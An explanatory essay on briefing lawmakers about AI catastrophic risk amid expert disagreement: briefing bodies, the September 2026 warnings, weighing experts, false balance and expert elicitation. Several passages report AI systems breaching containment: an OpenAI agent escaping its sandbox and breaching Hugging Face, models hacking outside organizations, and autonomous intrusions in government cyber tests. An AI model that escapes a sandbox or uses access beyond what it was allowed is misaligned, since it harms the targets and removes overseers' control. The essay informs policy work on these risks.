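# Briefing Lawmakers on AI Risk When the Experts Disagree

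## Who briefs lawmakers on AI, and what they have to summarize

A briefing is a short document or talk that prepares a lawmaker to decide a matter outside their expertise. Aides, parliamentary research services, think tanks and companies prepare briefings, and lawmakers use them before hearings and votes. AI is hard to brief on because specialists disagree so widely about its catastrophic risk, the chance that it causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse. The highest estimates are hundreds of times the lowest. Lawmakers cannot check these estimates, and the aides who have to summarize them on a page usually can't either.

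### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Two current Anthropic employees soon backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising very capable systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

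VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, collected these posts for the news site Axios. They called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise," but thought members of Congress should hear them because people inside the companies see models that the public does not. They also reported critics' view that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract rules that favor dominant firms. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his equity when he left.

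Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pushed his bill to make developers build in a "kill switch," and Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to ban superintelligence. One Democrat, the party's ranking member on a committee, disagreed with Coxon. "I think he's wrong," the member said on condition of anonymity, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member also thought it "would be a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do that work.

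Republican leaders saw little need to act. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), and days later he called the issue a "hoax." House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fears were overstated and said the companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support to move. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning while other AI researchers backed it. On September 16, a bipartisan group of representatives sent a letter urging House leaders to respond to these "warning shots" before a true catastrophe, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance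 AI guardrails* (2026).

An aide writing this up in the second week of September had a handful of social media posts and one probability from a man who had not explained how he reached it. The posts came from people with inside knowledge of the technology, and the president was calling the whole thing a conspiracy.

### Who writes the page

Much of what a member reads comes from the member's own aides or from committee staff, who work for the member and so may recommend a vote or an amendment. Aides work under "tremendous time pressure" and will not search one agency's website after another, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an essay in the newsletter First Branch Forecast. R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* reports that congressional committees have had 33% fewer staff than in 1994. Some aides now use AI for part of this work.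 In June 2026 Luna said that "most staff" use it, after a summary of one of her amendments reached the House Rules Committee with the phrase "Claude responded" still in it.

Aides can turn to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does confidential research for any member who asks. When Congress gave CRS its present form in 1970, it wanted specialists who would judge whether a proposal was advisable and project its results. First Branch Forecast's essay describes how CRS retreated from that role. After Republican leaders cut the legislature's support agencies in the 1990s, CRS managers grew afraid of angering members, and in 2004 they told staff to be "neutral" in public. Analysts protested that this meant they should "take no positions and reach no conclusions." For a time, managers told them not to end a report with a section titled "conclusion." The rule against taking positions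 on policy still stands. In *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery*, his testimony as a CRS analyst, Jaroscak (2026) reminded a House subcommittee that CRS "takes no position on the desirability of any specific policy."

That restraint matters more on AI than on most subjects. In 2019 the CRS staff union testified that reviewers sometimes stopped analysts from synthesizing the evidence and told them to report only what others had said. Readers of such a report learn who holds each view but little about which view has better support.

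CRS is also busy. It has about 400 policy analysts and attorneys, according to the website Legis1. In fiscal 2024 its staff answered 75,000 custom requests, nearly 190 for each analyst or attorney, and published about 1,000 new reports. CRS director Karen Donfried told a June 2026 hearing that if an office wants a fully cited memo on an impossible deadline, her staff may call and ask for "the urgent thing that your boss needs to know," according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. To try to save time, CRS had tested six AI models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), though some of those models must be outdated by now. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year to pay for better models and five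 technical staff.

The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal programs for Congress and has more freedom to advise. Its auditors make recommendations to agencies. The subtitle of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), for example, says that agencies "should collect and apply lessons learned" when they buy AI. Its technology assessments offer lawmakers policy options instead of recommendations. In May 2026 a GAO team began an assessment of AI in cybersecurity, and the last question it will address is which policy options, "if any," could help, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project list of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessors. Such work is slow. For a framework on how US competitiveness in AI compares with other countries', GAO staff searched the literature and then interviewed, surveyed and met with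 experts. The same team also writes two-page "spotlights" for readers with less time.

Congress had a body for this kind of question, the Office of Technology Assessment, until Speaker Newt Gingrich eliminated it in the 1990s. Nothing has fully replaced it, and funding is tight for what remains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in May 2026 that would cut the legislative branch's budget, excluding Senate items, by 1.7%, and voted 33 to 27 against extra funds for GAO.

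Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gives both Houses briefings that POST's *What we do* describes as impartial, accurate and peer-reviewed. They set out the evidence and the policy issues without campaigning for an answer. The best-known format is the POSTnote, a four-page summary based on research literature and interviews and reviewed by outside experts, according to w4mp's *POST Training for Academic Researchers*. Briefings on AI can go out of date quickly because the subject changes month by month and, under POST's *Editorial policy*, staff do not normally update a briefing when new information appears. For urgent matters, staff write shorter POSTbriefs and "rapid responses," according to the University of Bath's *House of Commons and Lords Libraries*.

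Specialists at the European Parliamentary Research Service analyze every substantial proposal for EU law and produce nearly 1,000 publications a year. *The debate on AI and jobs* (Pape, 2026) is typical of how they treat a dispute. It sets out how other reports sort jobs by their exposure to AI, and notes that expectations keep changing. Members who want policy options can go to STOA, the Parliament's body for assessing such options in science and technology, or question experts directly at a workshop. Lawmakers can also draw on two international assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which evaluate evidence and leave the choice of policy to governments.

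Lawmakers rely on the findings of their governments' own technical staff. In the United States, the main group works at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a November story that raised doubts about the center's independence. Lawmakers may now want to know who saw the center's test results first.

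Think tanks and campaigners are free to recommend policies. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page booklet for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ends with recommendations that range from better testing of AI systems to planning for failures. Its three authors had time to concentrate on one subject, which a CRS analyst with a queue of requests rarely has. Campaigners may have as much time, but they also have a cause to advance.

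The AI companies know the most about their own systems and have the most money at stake. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the coming generation of models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models*, 2026). The companies also disagree with one another, which helps a careful aide, but an office that hears from only one company will miss this. In September, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate talks on an AI bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026).

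In November, a group of 26 House members, including seven Republicans, founded a caucus that plans to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

### Three questions that briefings run together

Whoever writes the briefing has to cover what AI systems can do now, what harm could follow, and what government should do. It is easy to move from one to the next within a single sentence.

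Tests and incident records are evidence of what AI systems can do now. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Whether escapes like this could grow into a loss of control that kills people on a mass scale is a forecast, and people who agree on every detail of the breach can still disagree about it. Whether Congress should require a kill switch also depends on other questions, such as what the rule would cost and whether it would work.

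The September reactions show that a lawmaker's view of the risk doesn't always predict their view on policy. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. The anonymous ranking member thought Coxon was wrong about the harm but still supported the select committee that more worried Democrats were asking for. Speaker Johnson argued that the fears are overstated and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The China argument would hold even if the fears were sound, so an aide who lists Johnson only as a skeptic leaves out half of what he said.

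The FAS paper uses cyberattacks as an example. AI tools already make these attacks faster and cheaper and let less skilled attackers carry them out, but people draw different conclusions from the same tools. Those who regard AI as mostly hype think the worry is overrated. Those who regard AI as powerful but "normal" technology may expect defenses to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence foresee attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a regulatory revolution.

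The separation is imperfect. Systems often do well in tests and then fail in real use, according to the FAS paper, so even a statement about present abilities takes judgment. The separation still helps an aide decide which expert to call about which question. An engineer who measures how well models hack is an authority on that subject but has no special expertise on whether Congress should override state law.

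### Words for uncertainty

A handful of ideas about uncertainty come up in every dispute over AI risk, and briefings often blur them.

Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how strong the evidence and agreement behind a statement are. A tossed coin has a 50% likelihood of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is high because everyone knows how coins behave. Someone who has never watched cricket might also give a team a 50% chance of winning, but with almost no confidence. Readers can mistake low confidence for low likelihood. "We have little solid evidence on whether AI could kill everyone" is a statement about confidence, but a rushed reader may take it to mean that AI probably won't. Hubinger's 10% was a likelihood, and he didn't say how confident he was in it.

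Uncertainty can come from randomness or from lack of knowledge. Before a die is rolled, the result is up to chance. Once it has landed under a cup, the result is fixed, and the players could learn it by lifting the cup. This second kind is called epistemic uncertainty, and much of the doubt about AI catastrophe looks like it. For example, whether today's methods can control much more capable systems is a question with an answer, and research could uncover at least part of it. A wide spread of expert estimates is therefore partly a reason to fund better tests.

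Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A single wet or dry day is very little evidence either way. Nobody can build a track record of forecasting human extinction, because it can happen at most once and no one would be left to check the forecast. An aide can ask how the forecaster has done on nearer-term questions, but that is indirect evidence.

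P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Two people can give very different numbers without disagreeing, because they may have different events or deadlines in mind. The September warnings differed in both. Hubinger's figure covered the death of all humans within ten years. Marks included "similarly bad outcomes," spoke of the next few years and gave no number. Coxon's "end of the decade" was only about four years off. VandeHei and Allen summarized the warnings as saying that AI could destroy humans "this decade," while Solender, writing for the same news site two days later, put it as "in the next decade." A briefing that quotes a P(doom) should also state the event and the deadline.

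The evidence dilemma is that acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting for proof may mean acting too late. A town whose river has begun to flood in new places faces a similar choice. If the council builds a wall now, it may stand in the wrong spot for fifty years, but if the council waits for a flood to show the right spot, the houses there will be lost. The FAS paper describes lawmakers as being in much the same position on AI. It suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before the chance to act has passed.

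A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, illustrates a risk of acting early. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start," but if the federal rules turned out to be weak, states could not make up for them until the three years ended.

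## Choosing the experts and avoiding false balance

Sorting the questions tells an aide what kind of specialist to call, but two specialists of the same kind can still give opposite answers. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between them. His novice has no opinion on the subject, or none firm enough to use, and so can't evaluate an expert the way one physicist can evaluate another, by checking a few claims against what they already know.

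Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to make similar checks on people who claim knowledge: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track record.

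### Arguments, credentials and track records

Only another specialist can check most of the claims in an expert's argument, such as whether today's safety training will still work on much more capable models. But outsiders can check some of the arguments about AI. Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* that Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former research scientist at New York University, sees "a false sense of urgency" in the companies' warnings because any executive who fears AI could stop building it. People can weigh that argument without a computer science degree. One answer is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to rivals that don't, and an aide can take that answer back to the skeptics and see if they have a reply.

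Goldman thinks debates between experts are informative even when a novice can't follow everything. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign, since a witness can be coached to give them.

A credential summarizes other experts' opinions of a person. It helps when it certifies the skill in question, but no credential certifies skill at foreseeing AI catastrophe. A doctorate in machine learning shows that a university was satisfied with the holder's grasp of how to build and test models. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues more broadly that experts share most of the biases of novices and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly better than novices' or even chance. That seems too sweeping for an engineer who reports what a model did in a test,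 because the engineer isn't guessing, but it is a fair warning about the same engineer's estimate of the chance of human extinction.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because novices can eventually check some claims that only specialists could judge at first. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

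Some forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner. On September 21, 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that AI-enabled attacks would likely grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Software makers were then issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Chismon deserves some credit for his forecast, but he also co-wrote the post that announced the rise, and one good forecast is little evidence of a reliable forecaster.

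The technology industry may have a worse forecasting record. At a February 2026 session on science and AI governance, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said he had used his company's AI assistant to grade the industry's past predictions. The average grade was 25%, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). A chatbot's grades are a rough measure at best, but any office could repeat the exercise by hand on one company's forecasts. The result would be only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

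### Why ten experts can count as one

Goldman objects to settling a dispute by counting the experts on each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers.

The probability behind this is short. Call the disputed claim H, and suppose that expert X believes it. X's belief is evidence for H to the extent that X would be likelier to believe it if it were true than if it were false, which is the ratio P(X | H) / P(X | not H). If expert Y believes H as well, the two beliefs together are worth

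[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The second bracket is what Y adds for someone who already knows what X thinks. If Y always follows X, Y would agree whether or not H were true, so the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The bracket is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time but is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose a novice gives a hypothesis a 1% chance of being true, and each expert is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. Learning that one expert believes it raises the novice's estimate to about 2%. If ten experts reached that belief independently, the odds double ten times and the estimate rises to about 91%. If all ten rely on one source, the estimate stays at about 2%. For the same reason, three independent experts on one side outweigh a hundred followers of one person on the other, if all of them are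 equally reliable.

Experts can be independent in two ways. They can have separate evidence, as when scientists run different experiments, or one can check the other's reasons carefully and agree only after finding no flaws. Goldman doubts that a novice should assume either kind of independence by default, because the same third person or group so often influences people in one field.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, who gave the September warnings, had all worked at Anthropic. They had presumably seen many of the same models and heard many of the same arguments, and Hubinger and Marks spoke up in support of Coxon's post. Their warnings therefore count as more than one independent opinion but fewer than three. An aide could better judge how independent they are by asking each of them what they had seen that the others hadn't, and which objection had come closest to changing their mind. News stories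 about the posts don't count as additional opinions. An office should be just as careful when counting ten callers who describe AI risk as a hoax after the president has used the word.

### Who gains from a warning

Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs to show how money can influence research. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without any company researcher lying, since interests can also bias sincere judgments.

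The direction of financial bias is harder to judge with AI than with a drug, because the companies with the most to gain from selling AI are also issuing warnings about it. Downing suspects that "there's something else going on there." Representative Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican and former federal prosecutor, suspects that big companies want big government to suppress their smaller competitors, according to Prior. Both suspicions are reasonable, and Knott's would justify looking closely at who benefits from any rule a company proposes. But companies that want customers and investors have at least as strong a motive to play down anything that might lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

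When there are interests on both sides, the most telling statements are those that go against the speaker's own interests. Coxon's resignation and surrendered equity make him more credible, and a company's report that its own model misbehaved is credible for the same reason. A claim from someone with a motive may still be true, so it is worth checking. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace after both companies had reported that their models hacked into outside organizations, and an aide can check those incidents with the organizations that were hacked. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, took the recent incidents as "warning shots" and wanted Congress to act soon.

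Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because then the second opinion has the same defect as the first. AI research is vulnerable to this. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, acknowledges that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, depends extensively on industry funding and draws many attendees from industry. Consulting a university professor instead of a company's employee may therefore do less to avoid bias than it seems to. Goldman adds that researchers sometimes exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding. That could apply to people who study AI catastrophe for a living, since their field would shrink if the public stopped worrying.

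### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe

No profession covers the whole subject. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, why they fail and how fast they have improved. That knowledge is essential for judging whether a system could slip out of human control, but it includes little about wars, epidemics or governments, which partly determine whether a failure causes mass deaths. The researchers also disagree with each other. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, said at the February session that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, "don't always agree on what to expect for the future."

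Company staff see unreleased models and internal test results months before anyone else, while an outside professor may be arguing about last year's systems. But staff also have a financial stake, may not be free to tell all they know, and work with people who think about the problem as they do. Their reports of what they have seen deserve more weight than their forecasts.

Security specialists are the best witnesses on cyberattacks because they are used to thinking about adversaries who adapt, and they can test their claims by trying to break into systems. But most of their experience is with human attackers, so it may be a poor guide to an AI that pursues aims of its own.

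Economists know how new technologies have spread and what rules have cost. They can help lawmakers judge whether AI will change the world in three years or thirty, which greatly affects how much time Congress has. Their evidence comes from past technologies, though, and people who expect machines smarter than humans think the past is a bad guide, a claim that is itself in dispute.

Superforecasters have the strongest case on Goldman's fifth test, track record, because they have done well in forecasting tournaments, but they usually have no special knowledge of AI. They have less to gain from any particular answer than most of the others. Their forecasts about AI have been less accurate than their general reputation suggests.

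Consulting only one group of experts partly determines the answer an aide will get. It makes more sense to ask researchers and company staff what AI systems do, security specialists what attackers could do with them, and economists how fast the effects would spread. Forecasts of catastrophe draw on all these subjects, so they call for the widest range of experts and the least deference to any one of them.

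### How equal space misleads

An aide can easily create false balance by giving each side a paragraph when support for the two sides is unequal. The best-known evidence of this problem comes from news coverage of climate change.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, for news articles on "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 articles they found. In the sample, 340 articles discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming, which the UN's climate panel had affirmed with growing confidence. Of those 340, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35.29%, the group closest to what the scientists thought, gave both sides but stressed the human contribution.

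Equal space also gives people a reason to manufacture a second side. In 1998 the press obtained a plan drafted by an informal group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organizations. The group wanted to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

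Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at coverage of what to do about warming, and found that 78.20% of articles gave balanced attention to cautious and urgent action. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory measures. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objected that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. This is a good objection, and it applies to briefings on AI too. Scientists can establish that humans are warming the planet, but whether to respond with a tax or a mandate also depends on costs and values. A reporter who gives both sides equal room on that question may be doing the job properly.

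The newspaper study measured what reporters wrote, not what readers believed. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested readers directly and gave them an exact count of the experts on each side, which should have made the level of agreement easy to judge.

In the first set of experiments, people recruited online saw how many critics had given each of ten films positive, mixed or negative reviews, and estimated the film's overall score from 0 to 100. Critics had liked five of the films and split over the other five. One group saw only the counts. A second group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, with labels explaining how Koehler had picked them. In all three rounds, each with 195 to 301 participants, the second group distinguished less sharply between the good films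 and the mediocre ones. The effects were small to moderate (0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations), and the scores barely changed. In the first round, good films averaged 88.4 with the excerpts and 90.0 without. The effect was largest in the third round, when participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it. In that round, people who had read the excerpts also thought critics disagreed much more in general.

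The second experiment is closer to what a lawmaker reads. Koehler took four statements that a University of Chicago panel of leading economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed), and they largely agreed on surge pricing for taxis (86% to 4%). They were divided on automation's effect on wages (40% to 24%) and the minimum wage's effect on jobs (38% to 36%). Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw the percentages for one statement, and about half also read a comment from one economist on each side.

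The paired comments made readers see less agreement on the two high-consensus statements and made little difference on the two divided ones. Readers of the pair were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The differences were modest, explaining roughly 2% to 3% of the variation in answers. But these readers had the true percentages in front of them, and one comment from the 2% of economists who disagreed still made the 93% agreement seem weaker. The order of the comments also affected one measure. Readers rated the case for acting on expert opinion at 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed came first, and 2.87 when the dissenter came first.

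One possible reason is that people don't take into account how someone chose an example. Koehler describes an older study in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They knew the interviewer had picked him for his cruelty, but they still thought worse of prison guards in general.

Koehler's participants were online recruits who answered questions on films and economics, subjects on which few people hold fierce opinions. A congressional aide may read more carefully, and a member with a settled view may dismiss the dissenter altogether. Earlier experiments on vaccines and autism had found that balanced articles made readers see more disagreement among experts, though two other studies gave mixed results. Later climate experiments at Northwestern University had results similar to Koehler's. Balanced presentation led people to doubt the scientific consensus, according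 to the university's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). The university's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes how this happened whatever the source of the contrarian view, and how readers gave that view less weight when a statement stressed how widely experts agree.

### Why the climate remedy doesn't transfer

The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter still presents the dissenter but tells readers where most experts stand. The BBC's governing body and NPR have both adopted versions of it. It works best when experts have reached a consensus, and they have not reached one on AI catastrophe.

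Bommasani argues that no real mechanism exists for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence and identifies existing agreement, but it doesn't try to build new agreement. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change spend years debating to reach common positions, and nobody has organized AI researchers to do the same.

A poll of experts is less useful on AI risk than on climate change, because people disagree about who the experts are. The claim that 97% of climate scientists agree relies on a list of climate scientists, and few people dispute who belongs on it. A poll on AI catastrophe would get different results from company safety teams than from economists, and which group to ask is part of the dispute. Many people in either group would also be repeating the same few thinkers. When an aide writes that "most experts believe"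 something about loss of control, the claim depends on who was counted as an expert.

In Koehler's study, paired comments did little to distort readers' view of the minimum wage, because economists were split on it. Two opposing paragraphs are therefore a reasonable way to present the parts of the AI dispute where experts are similarly divided, but they mislead readers about the parts where experts largely agree, as economists did on the carbon tax.

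### Weighing one claim at a time

The aide has to weigh each claim in the briefing separately, asking who has direct evidence, how many of those people are independent of each other, and what they stand to gain. The aide states a well-supported claim plainly, with its limits, and gives any dissent a sentence. When informed people dispute a claim, the aide gives the main positions comparable space and includes the reasons for each.

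AI's offensive cyber ability now belongs in the first group. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. AISI designed it to test whether a model can find its own way into a realistic company network with no planted weakness, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

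The pace matters as much as the result. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, AISI reported at the time.

The result has limits that should be reported. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public can't simply do the same with the released version. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These limits matter when judging how easily someone could attack a real, well-guarded company, but there is still little doubt that the models can carry out a long, complicated intrusion by themselves.

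There are fewer independent sources than the headlines suggest. Press reports such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) repeat the institute's findings. The NCSC published its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), but the institute had consulted the NCSC when building its harder test networks, so the two aren't fully separate. Irregular, another evaluator, provides better support because it ran different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on Irregular's challenges involving real software and hardware, the model's success rate was 63% on the easy ones and 39% on the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Two evaluators found a sharp rise using different tests, which is enough to state the claim without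 hedging.

The evidence on whether attackers are already using these abilities is good, but it supports a narrower claim. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Chismon's view that AI favors attackers over defenders goes further than this evidence. It is the judgment of a well-placed official, and the aide should attribute it to him by name.

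Loss of control belongs in the second group. The July breach of Hugging Face and the other cases of models getting into outside systems are evidence that containment can fail, but people dispute the forecast based on them. Bengio is concerned because nobody has experience of machines smarter than people, so past evidence can't rule a disaster in or out. Skeptics can answer that the same lack of experience is a reason to wait before writing rules. An aide should give both positions with their reasons, and should not imply that the forecast is as well established as the cyber finding.

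The space a briefing gives a claim should depend on how severe the harm could be as well as on the evidence. Bengio argues that policymakers need to pay attention to a potentially catastrophic risk even if scientists can't prove it. A poorly understood danger of mass death may therefore deserve as many lines as a well-measured danger of theft, but the wording should still reflect how uncertain the evidence is.

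### The briefer's thumb on the scale

The obvious objection to weighing experts this way is that it brings in the briefer's opinion. Someone has to decide which experts are independent, whose funding matters and when two test results are enough, and a member who sees only the finished page can't separate the evidence from the briefer's judgment. By contrast, anyone can check whether each side got equal space. The managers at CRS who told analysts to report only what others had said were trying to protect the service from this accusation.

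The aide choosing the experts is a novice too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophical reply to Goldman and his successors, argues that judging the reliability of rival experts won't dependably lead a novice to a better-justified opinion. Goldman himself called his conclusion "decidedly mixed."

Giving two experts equal space doesn't remove the aide's opinion, because the aide still has to pick them. Pairing Hubinger with a mild doubter produces a very different page from pairing him with someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd. Koehler's readers also drew the wrong conclusion from a perfectly even pair. Both methods depend on judgment, but the aide can show that judgment more easily on a weighted page. If the aide writes "two evaluators, using different tests, with safeguards off," a colleague who disagrees can dispute any part of that. The colleague can't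 do this with a bare pair of quotations, which doesn't explain the aide's choice.

The philosophical objection is harder to answer, and it is strongest for claims where nobody has measured anything. On those claims, an aide has reason to do as little weighing as possible and to say openly that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The objection is much weaker for a claim like the cyber finding, where the aide mostly has to read the test conditions correctly.

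Some of the briefer's opinion will still get through, especially in the choice of which claims to include. The best protection is a second reader who holds the opposing view, and committees with majority and minority staff already have one available. The two will often disagree about what Congress should do, but if they also disagree about whether the models got into the network, one of them has misread the report.

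## Asking experts for probabilities

Some claims will still be unsettled after an aide has weighed every witness, and the member may still ask how likely the harm is. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get a probability from specialists when there is too little data to calculate one. Engineers used it to estimate the chance of reactor accidents decades before anyone tried it on AI. It can stop experts from answering different questions, copying each other or leaving out their reasons, and most quoted P(doom) figures have at least one of these problems. The estimates are still limited by what the experts know.

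### How an elicitation works

When a committee wants the probability of an AI catastrophe, the organizers first define the event so exactly that someone who could see the future would know whether it happened. "AI causes a catastrophe" is too vague. "AI is the main cause of more than a million deaths before January 1, 2031" is better, though people could still argue over "main cause." The organizers also tell the experts what to assume about government policy, because someone who expects strict rules will give a lower probability than someone who expects none. People who volunteer a number in public rarely specify this much. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The event is clear, but the sentence on its own gives no time frame.

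The organizers then choose a panel by written rules, so that nobody can pick members for the answers they are likely to give. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, admitted people with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Most invited experts do not take part. In this study, 163 of the 826 whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey.

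Many specialists have never estimated the probability of anything like this, so good organizers train them first. The panelists practice on questions with known answers and see how often they were right. Most people find that their ranges are too narrow. Very small probabilities need extra practice, because one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 both feel like "almost never."

Each expert next gives an estimate in private, because the most senior or most talkative member would sway the others if the panel met first. A single number doesn't show how unsure an expert is, so it helps to ask for a low and a high figure before a best guess, or to have each expert spread 100 points across the possible outcomes.

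The organizers send all the answers back to the panel, with the reasons but without the names. An expert may learn that a colleague has seen a test result she hasn't, or that half the panel counted a pandemic that terrorists caused with AI's help while the other half counted only harm from AI systems acting by themselves. Then everyone answers again in private. Differences that came from reading the question in two ways tend to disappear. People also move toward the middle because they dislike standing alone, so a narrower spread is weak evidence that the panel is closer to the truth.

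A proper write-up gives the exact question, who was on the panel, how many dropped out, the full spread of estimates, and the main reasons for the highest and lowest ones. An aide doesn't have time to survey hundreds of people this way, but could survey six by email over a week. That would be better than phoning the six and asking each a slightly different question.

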